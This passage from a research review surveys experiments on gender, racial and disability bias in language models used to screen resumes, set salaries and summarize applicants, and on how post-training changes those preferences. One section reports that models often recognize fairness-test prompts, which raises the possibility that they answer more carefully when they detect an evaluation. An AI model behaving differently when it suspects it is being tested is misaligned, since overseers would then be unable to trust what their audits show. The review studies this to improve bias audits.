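Two other differences between the studies are less likely to explain why their results differ. An and colleagues' main prompt gave only the job title, but their results held when they added a full job advertisement, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. They also used randomly assembled resumes, whereas Gao and colleagues compared identical profiles. Random differences in quality average out over hundreds of thousands of resumes, so random assembly should affect the precision of the estimate but not its direction.

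### Making a model choose between a man and a woman

Larger gender gaps appear when the model must choose between two candidates. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two resumes for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. It presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so that neither sex had the better resumes overall. The experiment covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each.

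The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time and the man 43.1 percent. All 22 models significantly favored women. The combined results also significantly favored women in every profession except carpenter, where the difference favored women but was not significant. Larger models and models that reason at length before answering were not consistently less biased.

Swapping the names shows how often the name decided the outcome. A model that judged only the resumes would choose the woman once and the man once in each pair of trials. Women won 56.9 percent of trials, which is 6.9 points above an even split, so the share of pairs in which the woman won twice must exceed the share in which the man won twice by double that, or 13.8 points. The woman therefore won both trials in at least 13.8 percent of pairs, and in those pairs the model chose the other resume when the names were swapped.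 Men were selected at 0.76 times the rate of women, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

Rozado then asked the same models to rate the same resumes one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women still scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and was not significant for any individual model. A preference too small to change a rating much can still affect which of several similar candidates is chosen, such as those on a shortlist.

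Several variations suggest that the names caused the gap. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9 percent. Replacing names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and giving each label equally often to the men's and women's resumes, removed the gap. Candidates of either sex won 53 percent of the time when only they listed their pronouns. List position mattered more than gender, as *Fragile preferences* also found. The candidate listed first won 63.5 percent of Rozado's comparisons.

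The preference for women also appears outside English. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 real resumes from finance and healthcare into the standard Japanese format and wrote the whole prompt in Japanese. They used 12 men's and 12 women's first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored women 0.16 points higher on average on a 10-point scale, equivalent to about one woman in six gaining a point because of her name. The difference was significant in four models but not in Llama 3.3 70B.

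### Experiments that find little or nothing

Some apparent bias is noise compared with the wrong baseline. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe making this mistake in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They divided the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups by the difference between two runs of the same request, and took the result, about 2.4, as evidence of bias.

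Six random numbers are usually more spread out than two. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six draws and 1.13 for two, a ratio of 2.25 even if names have no effect. Nearly all of the reported finding was therefore an artifact. Comparing the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeated runs would correct this.

With this correction, Morla and colleagues tested three Claude models and Llama-3.1-8B on hiring, lending and medical triage, using several prompts. They also tested whether the same groups tended to score higher from one profile to the next. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a significant pattern, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, between 1.44 and 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest group. This direction agrees with most of Gao and colleagues' results.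 However, the effect was small, less than a third of the ordinary variation between repeated answers, and the study used only 24 hiring profiles and five names per group.

The strongest evidence against a sizable racial gap in recent models comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). An earlier experiment on charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same happens in hiring, lending and triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

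The researchers took 12 of Morla and colleagues' profiles for each task and paired every profile with 40 names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. Before collecting data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each task and format, they would compare Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. Because 36 tests at the usual 5 percent level would be expected to produce about two false positives, they corrected for multiple testing. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after this correction.

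A result can fail to reach significance simply because the experiment was too small, so Vohra and Ravikiran used an equivalence test. In this test, the researcher first chooses a gap worth ruling out, and rules it out only if the entire 90 percent confidence interval is closer to zero than that gap. As their thresholds, they used the gaps from the charity experiment, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings.

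In hiring, ratings favored Black names over White names by 0.047 points, and the test ruled out a gap larger than 0.084. For rankings, the estimate from the first 150 groups of applicants was too imprecise, so the researchers added 600 more groups. The combined results ruled out a gap above 0.052 places, or one place in about 19 lists. The researchers disclose that they decided to add data after seeing the first estimate, which makes this test a little less convincing than one planned from the start. The rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a gap of the size found in the charity experiment.

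These limits are tight, but as with Lippens's scores, a small average difference in ratings could produce a larger callback gap, though nothing suggests that it did here. If 84 in every 1,000 applicants moved from a 3 to a 4 because of their name, an employer with a cutoff of 4 would have a callback gap of 8.4 percentage points.

In the yes-or-no results, which measure the callback gap directly, White names were ahead by 0.2 points. The confidence interval ran from 0.5 points in favor of White names to 0.2 points in favor of Black names. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found a 1.04-point gap in favor of Black names in Qwen3.5-397B, a model both studies tested.

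The results may differ because of the applicant profiles. Each racial group received 600 yes-or-no hiring decisions across the five models, so 0.2 points is about one decision. The interval could only be this narrow if each model gave nearly every profile the same answer under all 40 names. Most of the 12 profiles were probably clear acceptances or clear rejections, so the name could rarely change the decision. Gao and colleagues used thousands of profiles, and Qwen3.5-397B gave different answers to the two applicants in 5.6 percent of pairs. A small preference that affects only borderline applicants would appear in their experiment but could easily be missed in the other.

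Vohra and Ravikiran's results do not refute Rozado's either, because their models could give tied ranks, whereas Rozado's had to choose. Vohra and Ravikiran also turned off extended reasoning wherever they could. When they turned it on for two models in an exploratory check on one task, the small rating advantage for Black names shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009.

One check in their paper also shows how differences between profiles can be mistaken for name bias. When they reworded the instructions, Black names scored 0.32 points lower, a large gap for this experiment. But a flaw in how they had assigned names had given Black-named applicants weaker profiles. When they compared names on the same profiles, the effect of the rewording was close to zero.

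### Whether models recognize the test

A model that detects a fairness test could answer more carefully than it would for a real employer. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by showing each model a request it had already answered and asking about its purpose. When the request contained four identical resumes with names from different racial groups, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options every time. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, they identified it as a fairness or bias test in 89 percent of cases.

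The models gave the same description equally often when the four resumes differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so they probably recognize the test from the near-identical resumes rather than from the names. They also tied all four applicants in every group, whichever detail differed. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the correct answer for identical resumes, so this kind of test can't show whether a model would favor anyone among applicants with real differences.

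To disguise the test, the researchers used resumes of different quality and rotated the names among them, so that each racial group had the stronger resumes equally often. When the models were asked to describe the requests in their own words, they then called only 2 percent of them fairness tests. When they were given a list of options, they chose "fairness test" for 70 percent of the requests, but also for 74 percent of similar requests that did not vary race. Including that option evidently encourages models to choose it.

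When models were shown a single resume, their responses never identified the task as a fairness test unprompted. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains the results of Gao and colleagues or An and colleagues, who showed one applicant at a time. Recognition is a bigger concern in side-by-side tests with identical resumes. Even there, a model's ability to identify a request's purpose when asked doesn't prove that it used that information while answering.

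### Salaries and summaries

The preference for women in many of these experiments does not extend to pay. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 resumes, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Each model played two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

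However, the versions differed in more than the name. The men's versions used "Mr." and "he/him" and described the applicant with words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the women's versions used "Mrs." or "Ms.", "she/her" and words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, whatever the person's sex.

Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 of the resumes, with White and Black names. They combined each kind of name line (name, title and pronouns) with each kind of wording, making four versions:

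- male name line, male-coded wording
- male name line, female-coded wording
- female name line, male-coded wording
- female name line, female-coded wording

Comparing versions with the same wording isolates the effect of the name line, and comparing versions with the same name line isolates the effect of the wording. The two effects add up to the total difference between the original male and female versions. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average salary estimate for the original female version, with "ns" for effects that were not significant. Only four models were tested because GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

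| Model | Role | Male name line | Male-coded wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41 (ns) | +1.03 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19 (ns) | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45 (ns) | +1.51 |
| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47 (ns) | +2.85 |

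The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the name line did so in only four. Where the name line had a significant effect, it accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the total. This is evidence that some models estimate higher pay for men as such, but it is weaker than the uniform result of the main experiment suggests.

GPT-4o-mini's apparent gender bias varied with the type of output. The model favored women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' phone-screen decisions and chose women more often in Rozado's comparisons. It gave the male versions higher estimates in the main salary experiment, but the name line alone had no clear effect. Depending on the result, the model could seem biased toward women, biased against them or close to neutral. The prompts and resumes also differed between the experiments, so the type of output can't be the whole explanation.

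Racial differences in salary were less consistent than gender differences. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. The Asian profiles tended to rank highest and the White and Native American profiles lowest. The models often failed to identify the race of the White and Native American profiles, so this ranking may partly reflect how clearly a profile signaled minority status.

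An employer may also have a model summarize each resume for a recruiter or another model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million such summaries with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They built 1,073 resumes from standard US government descriptions of job tasks, paired each with real job postings, and varied only the name to signal one of eight combinations of race and gender. Every summary had three sentences on the applicant's experience and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job.

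Changing the name had little effect on the factual sentences. The fourth sentence sometimes changed more, especially with the three open models. In one example, Llama used the phrase "ability to direct staff" for a chief executive applicant with an Asian woman's name, but "staff management" when the applicant had a Black man's name. The second phrase implies that the applicant has already managed staff.

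To see if such differences matter, the researchers had two models rate the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. They then counted how often two versions of the same applicant fell on opposite sides of a cutoff. If *k* of the eight versions pass, the share of pairs that disagree is:

*k*(8 − *k*) / 28

If two of the eight versions pass, for example, 12 of the 28 possible pairs disagree, or 43 percent. Two models rated summaries written by Gemma, one of the open models. At a cutoff of 6, an average of 8.8 percent of pairs disagreed for one rating model and 10.2 percent for the other when they received only the fourth sentence, which contains the evaluation. The average was 4.4 percent for both with the full summary, and 5.6 and 2.9 percent with the original resumes. Full summaries were therefore about as stable as resumes overall, and the extra instability came mainly from using the evaluative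 sentence alone.

Ratings of the original resumes differed systematically between groups, but ratings based on the fourth sentence alone showed little or no systematic difference. Names could change an individual's result without consistently helping or hurting any group. The researchers also ran every request twice with the name unchanged. When a new name changed the wording of the fourth sentence by an unusually large amount, the wording also changed unusually between runs with the same name in 72 to 88 percent of cases. Most of these applicants would therefore have been affected by random variation whatever their names. This is a problem for them, but it would not by itself shift an occupation toward one race or gender.

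## What post-training does to a model's preferences

Most newer models in these experiments favored women, and many favored Black names. The source of these preferences matters for the feedback loop. If they come from the training text, a change in the text could change them. If they come from post-training, they could change or stay the same regardless of what happens to the text.

A base model picks up which words occur together as it learns to predict text. For example, it learns which names and pronouns tend to appear near "nurse" or "engineer". *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that one base model closely matched the proportions of men and women its training text associated with each occupation. Post-training can add norms about how to treat people. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Later stages train it to produce answers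 that people or automatic checks rate highly.

In a finished model, a preference for women engineers might reflect a norm against discrimination or text that celebrates women engineers. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) offered post-training as a possible explanation for inconsistent name preferences, and Gao and colleagues suspected that it caused the reversal after GPT-3.5. Hoffstedde and colleagues also suspected post-training but acknowledged that their design could not show it. Researchers can find out by giving the same model the same task before and after post-training. Because the original training text is the same in both tests, any systematic change must come from post-training.

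In an early experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested models at several points during training on human feedback. For *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, they asked each model whether a student should be admitted to a law class, changing only the student's stated race. With no further instructions, their largest model favored White students by 3 percentage points. When they told it not to rely on race, the gap closed after about 600 training steps, and further training produced a preference for Black students. More post-training could therefore push a model past equal treatment, at least when the prompt told it not to rely on race.

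### The same models before and after

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) ran the largest comparison for hiring, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 models (20 post-trained and nine base) on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They formed ten matched pairs, each with a post-trained model and its base version.

They generated 100 candidates per occupation from public data on the skills, education and experience it requires. Each resume came in eight versions, which stated outright whether the candidate was male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. Each model made 70,800 choices between two different candidates for the same job, answering "1" or "2". Because the candidates differed in qualifications as well as demographics, a regression could estimate how much weight the model gave to each.

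The weight on a demographic trait is a log discrimination ratio, the natural logarithm of how often the model picks a candidate with the trait relative to an otherwise identical one without it:

log DR = ln(rate with the trait / rate without it)

The 20 post-trained models picked women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men (a combined value of 0.119, where zero means equal treatment and e^0.119 is about 1.13). Choosing between two such candidates, they would pick the woman about 53 percent of the time. The models picked Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than candidates without a disability. Every post-trained model favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates.

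The matched pairs show how much of this preference appeared after post-training. The last two columns convert each log ratio into the chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical candidate.

| Trait | Log ratio, base | Log ratio, post-trained | Growth | Chance of winning, base | Chance of winning, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% | 50.5% | 52.4% |
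| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% | 49.1% | 47.8% |

A woman's chance of beating an otherwise identical man rose by about 2.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe this change as amplification by 396 percent, which is correct but large mainly because the starting effect was small.

Much of the growth may also come from the models answering less randomly, rather than from stronger demographic preferences. The base models chose almost at random, and qualifications explained almost none of their decisions. When a model answers less randomly, every weight in this kind of regression grows, including those on education and experience. The weights on the five qualifications grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their original size, compared with about 5 times for being female or Black and 2.5 times for being disabled.

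A fairer measure is how much work experience would offset each effect. Being female had the same effect as 3.3 months of experience in the base models and 3.8 months in the post-trained ones. For Black candidates, the figure rose from 2.4 months to 2.9. The disability penalty shrank by this measure, from 4.4 months to 2.6. Applicants still face the larger absolute effect after post-training, but most of what changed is that the models started to do the task. The word "amplification" suggests instead that their priorities changed.

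Wang and colleagues also compare the models with human employers. In their main benchmark, an international meta-analysis of 169 experiments, Black candidates received 32 percent fewer positive responses. The experiment by Kline and colleagues implies a shortfall of only about 8 percent. The models' bias ran in the opposite direction from the employers' in both cases, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the benchmark. The tasks also differed, since employers could respond to both applicants but the models had to pick one.

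### Credentials and missing information

Differences in how post-trained models credited skills and experience help explain the preferences. The models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in skills raised the log odds of selection by 0.19 for a White man without a disability and by 0.32 for an otherwise similar woman. Women and Black candidates also got slightly more credit for each year of experience, while disabled candidates got slightly less.

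The effect of gender should therefore depend on how skilled the candidates are. If women with average skills have an advantage of about 0.12, women one standard deviation above average would have an advantage of about 0.25, and women one standard deviation below would have almost none. This gives some support to the idea that GPT-3.5 could favor women in one experiment and men in another because the experiments used such different cutoffs, although Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5.

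The other mechanism appears when information is missing. Resumes for candidates with no work experience omitted that section and the skills it would have described. With these resumes, the post-trained models' preference for women shrank from 0.14 to 0.10, and their penalty for disabled candidates grew from 0.07 to 0.12. Black candidates' advantage also shrank, but not significantly across the 20 models.

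Wang and colleagues estimate that, for a candidate with average qualifications, post-training's extra credit was worth 0.140 to women, 0.061 to Black candidates and 0.037 to disabled candidates. The added penalties for missing information averaged only 0.011 to 0.015. These figures help explain why disabled candidates gained less than the others, but not why they ended up worse off, since the two effects together would have helped them slightly. In the regression, a penalty that applies regardless of qualifications accounts for the loss, though its estimate is imprecise.

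### Looking for the cause in Olmo 3

Most developers do not publish their post-training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo 3 models, so Wang and colleagues could search the 110,295 safety examples used in fine-tuning. They found that 5.8 percent mentioned gender, 5.1 percent race and 4.6 percent disability. The differences were larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race.

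This fits the idea that the models learned weaker norms about disability, but the comparison covers only three groups in one dataset. Race appeared more often than gender in the equal-standing examples, yet women had the larger advantage across the matched pairs. Retraining the model with more examples about disability would test the idea much better.

Word counts explain the preference for women even less well. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that words for women appeared only 7.7 percent more often than words for men in the same fine-tuning data, and that mentions of the 15 occupations they studied mostly referred to men. Yet the fine-tuned model was more likely than the base model to assume that a worker was a woman. If norms caused this, the model probably learned them from how the examples discuss people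 rather than how often they mention each gender.

Wang and colleagues also examined Olmo 3's internal activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. They changed one demographic label at a time and measured how far the activations moved toward choosing that candidate. At the final layer, post-training shifted this effect by +0.27 for women, +0.44 for Black candidates and −0.08 for disabled candidates. Because the final layer feeds directly into the answer, this partly measures the same preference again. The analysis shows where in the model the groups diverge but doesn't explain the cause.

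Conversely, a difference inside a model may not appear in its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found a direction in three post-trained models' activations that tracked how expert the user seemed to be. Pushing one model's activations along this direction raised the share of job candidates it would hire from 50 to 75 percent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 25 percent. Stating a user's demographics moved the activations along this direction even when it did not change the reading level of the answers. The evidence is weaker for race and gender than for income, since Fuentes and Mueller also report no significant differences by race or gender. Still, equal outputs on one test do not prove that post-training has removed an association.

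### A larger advantage in better-paid occupations

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, post-trained models favored women more in occupations with higher wages. They picked women about 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men in occupations with average wages, about 15 percent more often in those one standard deviation above average on the log wage scale, and about 10 percent more often in those one standard deviation below. The base models showed no clear wage gradient, and the matched pairs indicate that post-training introduced it. For Black candidates, the gradient was weaker and not quite statistically significant.

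The extra credit for women's qualifications could explain this, because candidates for well-paid jobs tend to have more qualifications. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

An earlier experiment, *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), found nearly the opposite. It gave six open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", described as equally qualified. The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4 percent for a Mistral model to 87.3 percent for a Google model. After Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cutoff so that it chose men and women equally often overall, most models still picked women for lower-paid jobs, with a gap in advertised pay of about 9 to 57 percent. Llama 3 instead picked women for jobs that paid about 16 percent more.

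Both experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B. It chose women 41 percent of the time for the Indian advertisements but favored them in Wang and colleagues' test. The Indian test supplied no resumes, so the models had only a title and the job description, with no credentials to give women extra credit for. The labor markets and prompts also differed. The wage gradient therefore applies to models comparing full American resumes, and it may not hold when a model has little information.

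### When names replace stated demographics

Employers rarely give a screener a form that lists each applicant's race and disability. An explicit label may also trigger norms that a name does not. The difference may be small for gender, since Rozado's experiment found that adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised women's share of wins by only 2 points. Nobody has run a similar check for race on these matched pairs.

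*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models. Only one of these, Olmo 3, was also among Wang and colleagues' matched pairs. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Names signaled race and gender, and graduation dates signaled age. Post-training raised the selection rate of applicants with Black names by 1.5 percentage points relative to those with White names, and that of women by 1.1 points relative to men. It lowered the rate for applicants over 40 by 3.6 points relative to younger ones.

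A few unusual models produced much of the racial and gender change. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had penalized Black names by about 7 points, the racial shift was close to zero. Without Nemotron Nano 3, the shift toward women fell to 0.5 points. The age penalty was more consistent, growing in eight of the ten models, but the resumes listed only one job title, so a model may have treated an early graduation date as a sign of slow career progress.

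The base models' skill at the task also matters. Five already gave substantial weight to whether an applicant's skills matched the job, and the other five gave it much less. The table shows the average of Bone and colleagues' published estimates for each group, in percentage points.

| Base models | Change for Black names | Change for women | Change for over-40s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded strongly to skills (Ernie, Falcon, GLM, Olmo, Qwen) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
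| Responded weakly to skills (Gemma, Granite, Ministral, Moonlight, Nemotron) | +4 | +3 | −5 |

Where the base model could already do the task, post-training did not increase the average preference for women or Black names. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Bone and colleagues did not plan this comparison. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that the nearly random choices of Wang and colleagues' base models are evidence that the training text contains little bias. Those models may have had preferences that this kind of prompt could not bring out.

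Bone and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. The base model favored Black names by 2 points, but this preference disappeared during supervised fine-tuning. The preference for women stayed at about 2.5 points throughout. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' internal measurements of the same size of model had moved toward both Black and female candidates. The results may differ because the teams used slightly different releases, or because the model responds differently to the words "Black or African American" than to a name.

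Post-training also made the models' decisions more similar. At least nine of the ten models rejected the same applicant in 17.3 percent of cases, up from 5.6 percent for the base models. Most of the increase came from shared judgments about qualifications rather than shared demographic bias. Still, an applicant whom one model rejects may also be rejected by an employer that uses another.

### What remains of the training text

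Post-training can change a preference without erasing what the model learned earlier. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models assigned higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to versions with the stereotype reversed. In one model, most of this tendency appeared in the first 7 percent of its training on text, and the tendency changed little in later training, including post-training.

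Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't fully settle where a preference began, because fine-tuning may bring out something the base model had already learned. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped fine-tuning data between base models. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. These were mostly biases in reasoning, such as being swayed by how a question is worded, so the result may not extend to hiring preferences.

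Gadhia and colleagues' experiment shows that post-training can give a model a new preference without removing its old stereotypes. They had the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the odds that a worker was a woman by 2.3, and after all post-training the odds were 3.1 times the base model's. An increase of that size would raise women's share of an occupation from 50 to 76 percent, but only from 5 to 14 percent in an occupation the base model wrote as almost entirely male. Carpenters and mechanics therefore remained overwhelmingly male in the stories.

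A model therefore does not necessarily reproduce the skew in its training text when it chooses whom to hire. Suppose more women become engineers and later writing reflects this. The next base model might associate engineering with women more strongly, but its developer's post-training could strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect on hiring. A developer could also change the model's preference from one release to the next even if the workforce stayed the same. This weakens the case for the simplest version of the feedback loop, in which each model's hiring preferences match the workforce described in its training text.

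It is still possible that post-training raises women's chances in every occupation while the differences between occupations come from the pretraining text. The base models that Wang and colleagues tested favored women more in occupations where women made up more of the workforce. In the post-trained models this pattern was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate of the change was too imprecise to show that post-training had removed it.

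## Do models favor the group that already predominates in an occupation?

A model's effect on the feedback loop depends more on how its preference varies between occupations than on its average preference. A screener that favored women equally everywhere would raise their share of the workforce in both engineering and nursing. A screener that favored whichever group already predominates would lower women's share in engineering and raise it in nursing, widening the gap between the two occupations.

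### How opposite effects average to zero

Suppose engineering and nursing each attract 1,000 equally qualified applicants. Women make up 10 percent of the engineering applicants and 90 percent of the nursing applicants. In each occupation, a screener that favors the group already predominant in the workforce advances 23 percent of the larger group of applicants and 17 percent of the smaller one.

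In engineering, the model advances 17 of the 100 women and 207 of the 900 men. In nursing, it advances 207 of the 900 women and 17 of the 100 men. Overall, 224 of 1,000 women and 224 of 1,000 men advance, so the callback gap is zero. Within each occupation, though, the smaller group advances at 17% and the larger at 23%, a ratio of 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule.

The table compares this screener with one that treats everyone equally and one that advances 23 percent of women and 17 percent of men in both occupations.

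| Screener | Women among advanced engineers | Women among advanced nurses | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 10.0% | 90.0% | 80.0 |
| Uniform preference for women | 13.1% | 92.4% | 79.3 |
| Workforce-matching preference | 7.6% | 92.4% | 84.8 |

A model can have both kinds of preference at once. Let *s* be women's workforce share in percent and *g* the callback gap, counted as positive when women are ahead. A simple description of the model is then:

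*g* = *a* + *b*(*s* − 50)

Here *a* is the gap in an evenly mixed occupation, and *b* is the change in the gap for each percentage point increase in women's share of the occupation. If a model favors women by the same amount in every occupation, *a* is positive and *b* is zero, whereas if it favors only whichever group predominates, *a* is zero and *b* is positive.

The test for workforce matching is therefore whether *b* is above zero. An experiment on one occupation can't estimate *b*, and an experiment on a handful can estimate it only roughly. Checking which group is ahead in each occupation isn't enough, because if *a* is large, women will be ahead in every occupation even if the model favors them much more in nursing than in engineering.

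### Six models and 98 occupations

The most direct test so far is *Automating inequality?*, which a team from Bocconi University in Milan published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on November 16, 2026. Antipov (2026) describes it in detail in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. The team chose 98 occupations in the US labor market and six models: Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

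The models first wrote 35,280 resumes, or 60 per model for each occupation if divided evenly. The prompts differed only in the applicant's gender. The models then scored the applicants' suitability and suggested a salary for each.

Across all occupations, men and women scored about the same. In occupations where women hold at most 10 percent of the jobs, women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men. Where women hold more than 80 percent, they scored higher than men by about the same margin. A near-zero *a* and a positive *b* would produce this pattern.

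The team also simulated a first filter that passes only some applicants to the next stage. In occupations with under 10 percent women, a woman's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. Whether this would count as adverse impact under the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the filter is. If 50 percent of men passed, women's pass rate would be about 90 percent of men's. If fewer than 24 percent of men passed, it would be less than four-fifths of men's, because 4.8 is a fifth of 24.

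Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, thinks this canceling explains why earlier experiments contradicted each other. He adds in *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), SMC España's collection of expert reactions, that a model could look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That slightly overstates the problem, because if the gap favors men at one end of the range and women at the other, it is probably close to zero somewhere in between. Canceling also can't explain results such as Rozado's, in which women were ahead in nearly all of 70 professions.

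The finding is open to doubt because the team may not have planned in advance to group occupations by women's share. The project's May 2024 registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass 2024), lists gender differences in the generated resumes and in screening rates as its two main outcomes. The public entry mentions "various occupations", but the analysis plan is private. Researchers who can divide 98 occupations in many ways have a good chance of finding some division that produces a gap.

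In the abstract for a December 2024 talk, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) had already reported that the effects were particularly pronounced in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. I would worry more about this pattern if it had appeared only in the final paper.

The same abstract also stated that the models discriminated against women overall, but by 2026 that average penalty in screening had nearly disappeared. Most of the six models in the published experiment came out after the talk, so newer models may explain the change. If so, *a* moved toward zero while some of the disadvantage in mostly male occupations remained. That would fit the idea that post-training shifts a model's general preference more easily than its associations with particular jobs. This explanation is tentative because the team may also have changed its prompts or analysis.

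### Gender in the wording of a resume

Unlike in an ordinary name experiment, men and women started with different resumes. When the prompt described a woman, the models more often wrote that the applicant was friendly, helped colleagues and took on extra duties. Antipov points out that such qualities rarely lead to promotion.

The team removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from the resumes, then trained a separate program to guess whether a model had written each one for a man or a woman. The program was right 81 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. An employer who deleted names from these resumes would therefore leave many clues to gender. But Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) rightly cautions that the figure applies to resumes that models wrote in an experiment. It doesn't measure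 how well an employer could guess the gender of real applicants.

The team then separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the stated gender. Models scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, and the wording also affected the score by itself. A woman who used a model to write her resume could therefore receive a lower score at screening both because of the model's wording and because of her stated gender.

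The differences in content became smaller when the prompts included detailed information about education and experience, but the bias in scoring remained. Most applicants can supply a real work history, so the resumes in the main experiment probably contain more stereotyped material than real applicants' resumes would.

According to Stanford University (2025), Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT invent more than 34,500 resumes for 54 occupations, using typical men's or women's names. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced than the men. When it then rated the resumes, it rated older men highest, even when their resumes had started from the same information as the women's. These results pool all 54 occupations, so they can't show whether the men's advantage was larger in mostly male ones.

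Gendered wording did not appear in every language and on every measure. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found no broad difference in the number of agentic or communal words between the men's and women's resumes that several families of models wrote in German. Agentic words express traits such as ambition and assertiveness, and communal words express traits such as warmth and cooperation.

This is limited evidence that the writing is neutral, because a word list can detect only the words on it, whereas a trained program can use any regular difference in the text. For example, if women's resumes mentioned onboarding new colleagues more often, the program could learn to use that difference even if none of those words were on the list. The two findings also concern different languages, so they don't necessarily conflict.

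### Pay, names and instructions

Unlike their scores, the models' salary suggestions favored men on average. When the Bocconi team stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6 percent less for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference was about $186, or 3.7 percent, in occupations where the real pay gap between men and women is especially large.

The average is similar in size to the gaps that Keita and colleagues found, and Carrasco Farré notes that it is far smaller than the actual pay gap. Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026) reports a separate Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, which also found that salary advice for the same candidate differed by gender. A model can evidently score men and women alike on average and still recommend lower pay for women.

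When a man's or woman's name replaced the stated gender, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency. Employers' systems usually have the applicant's name, so an experiment that states the gender instead could misjudge a model such as GPT-5.4.

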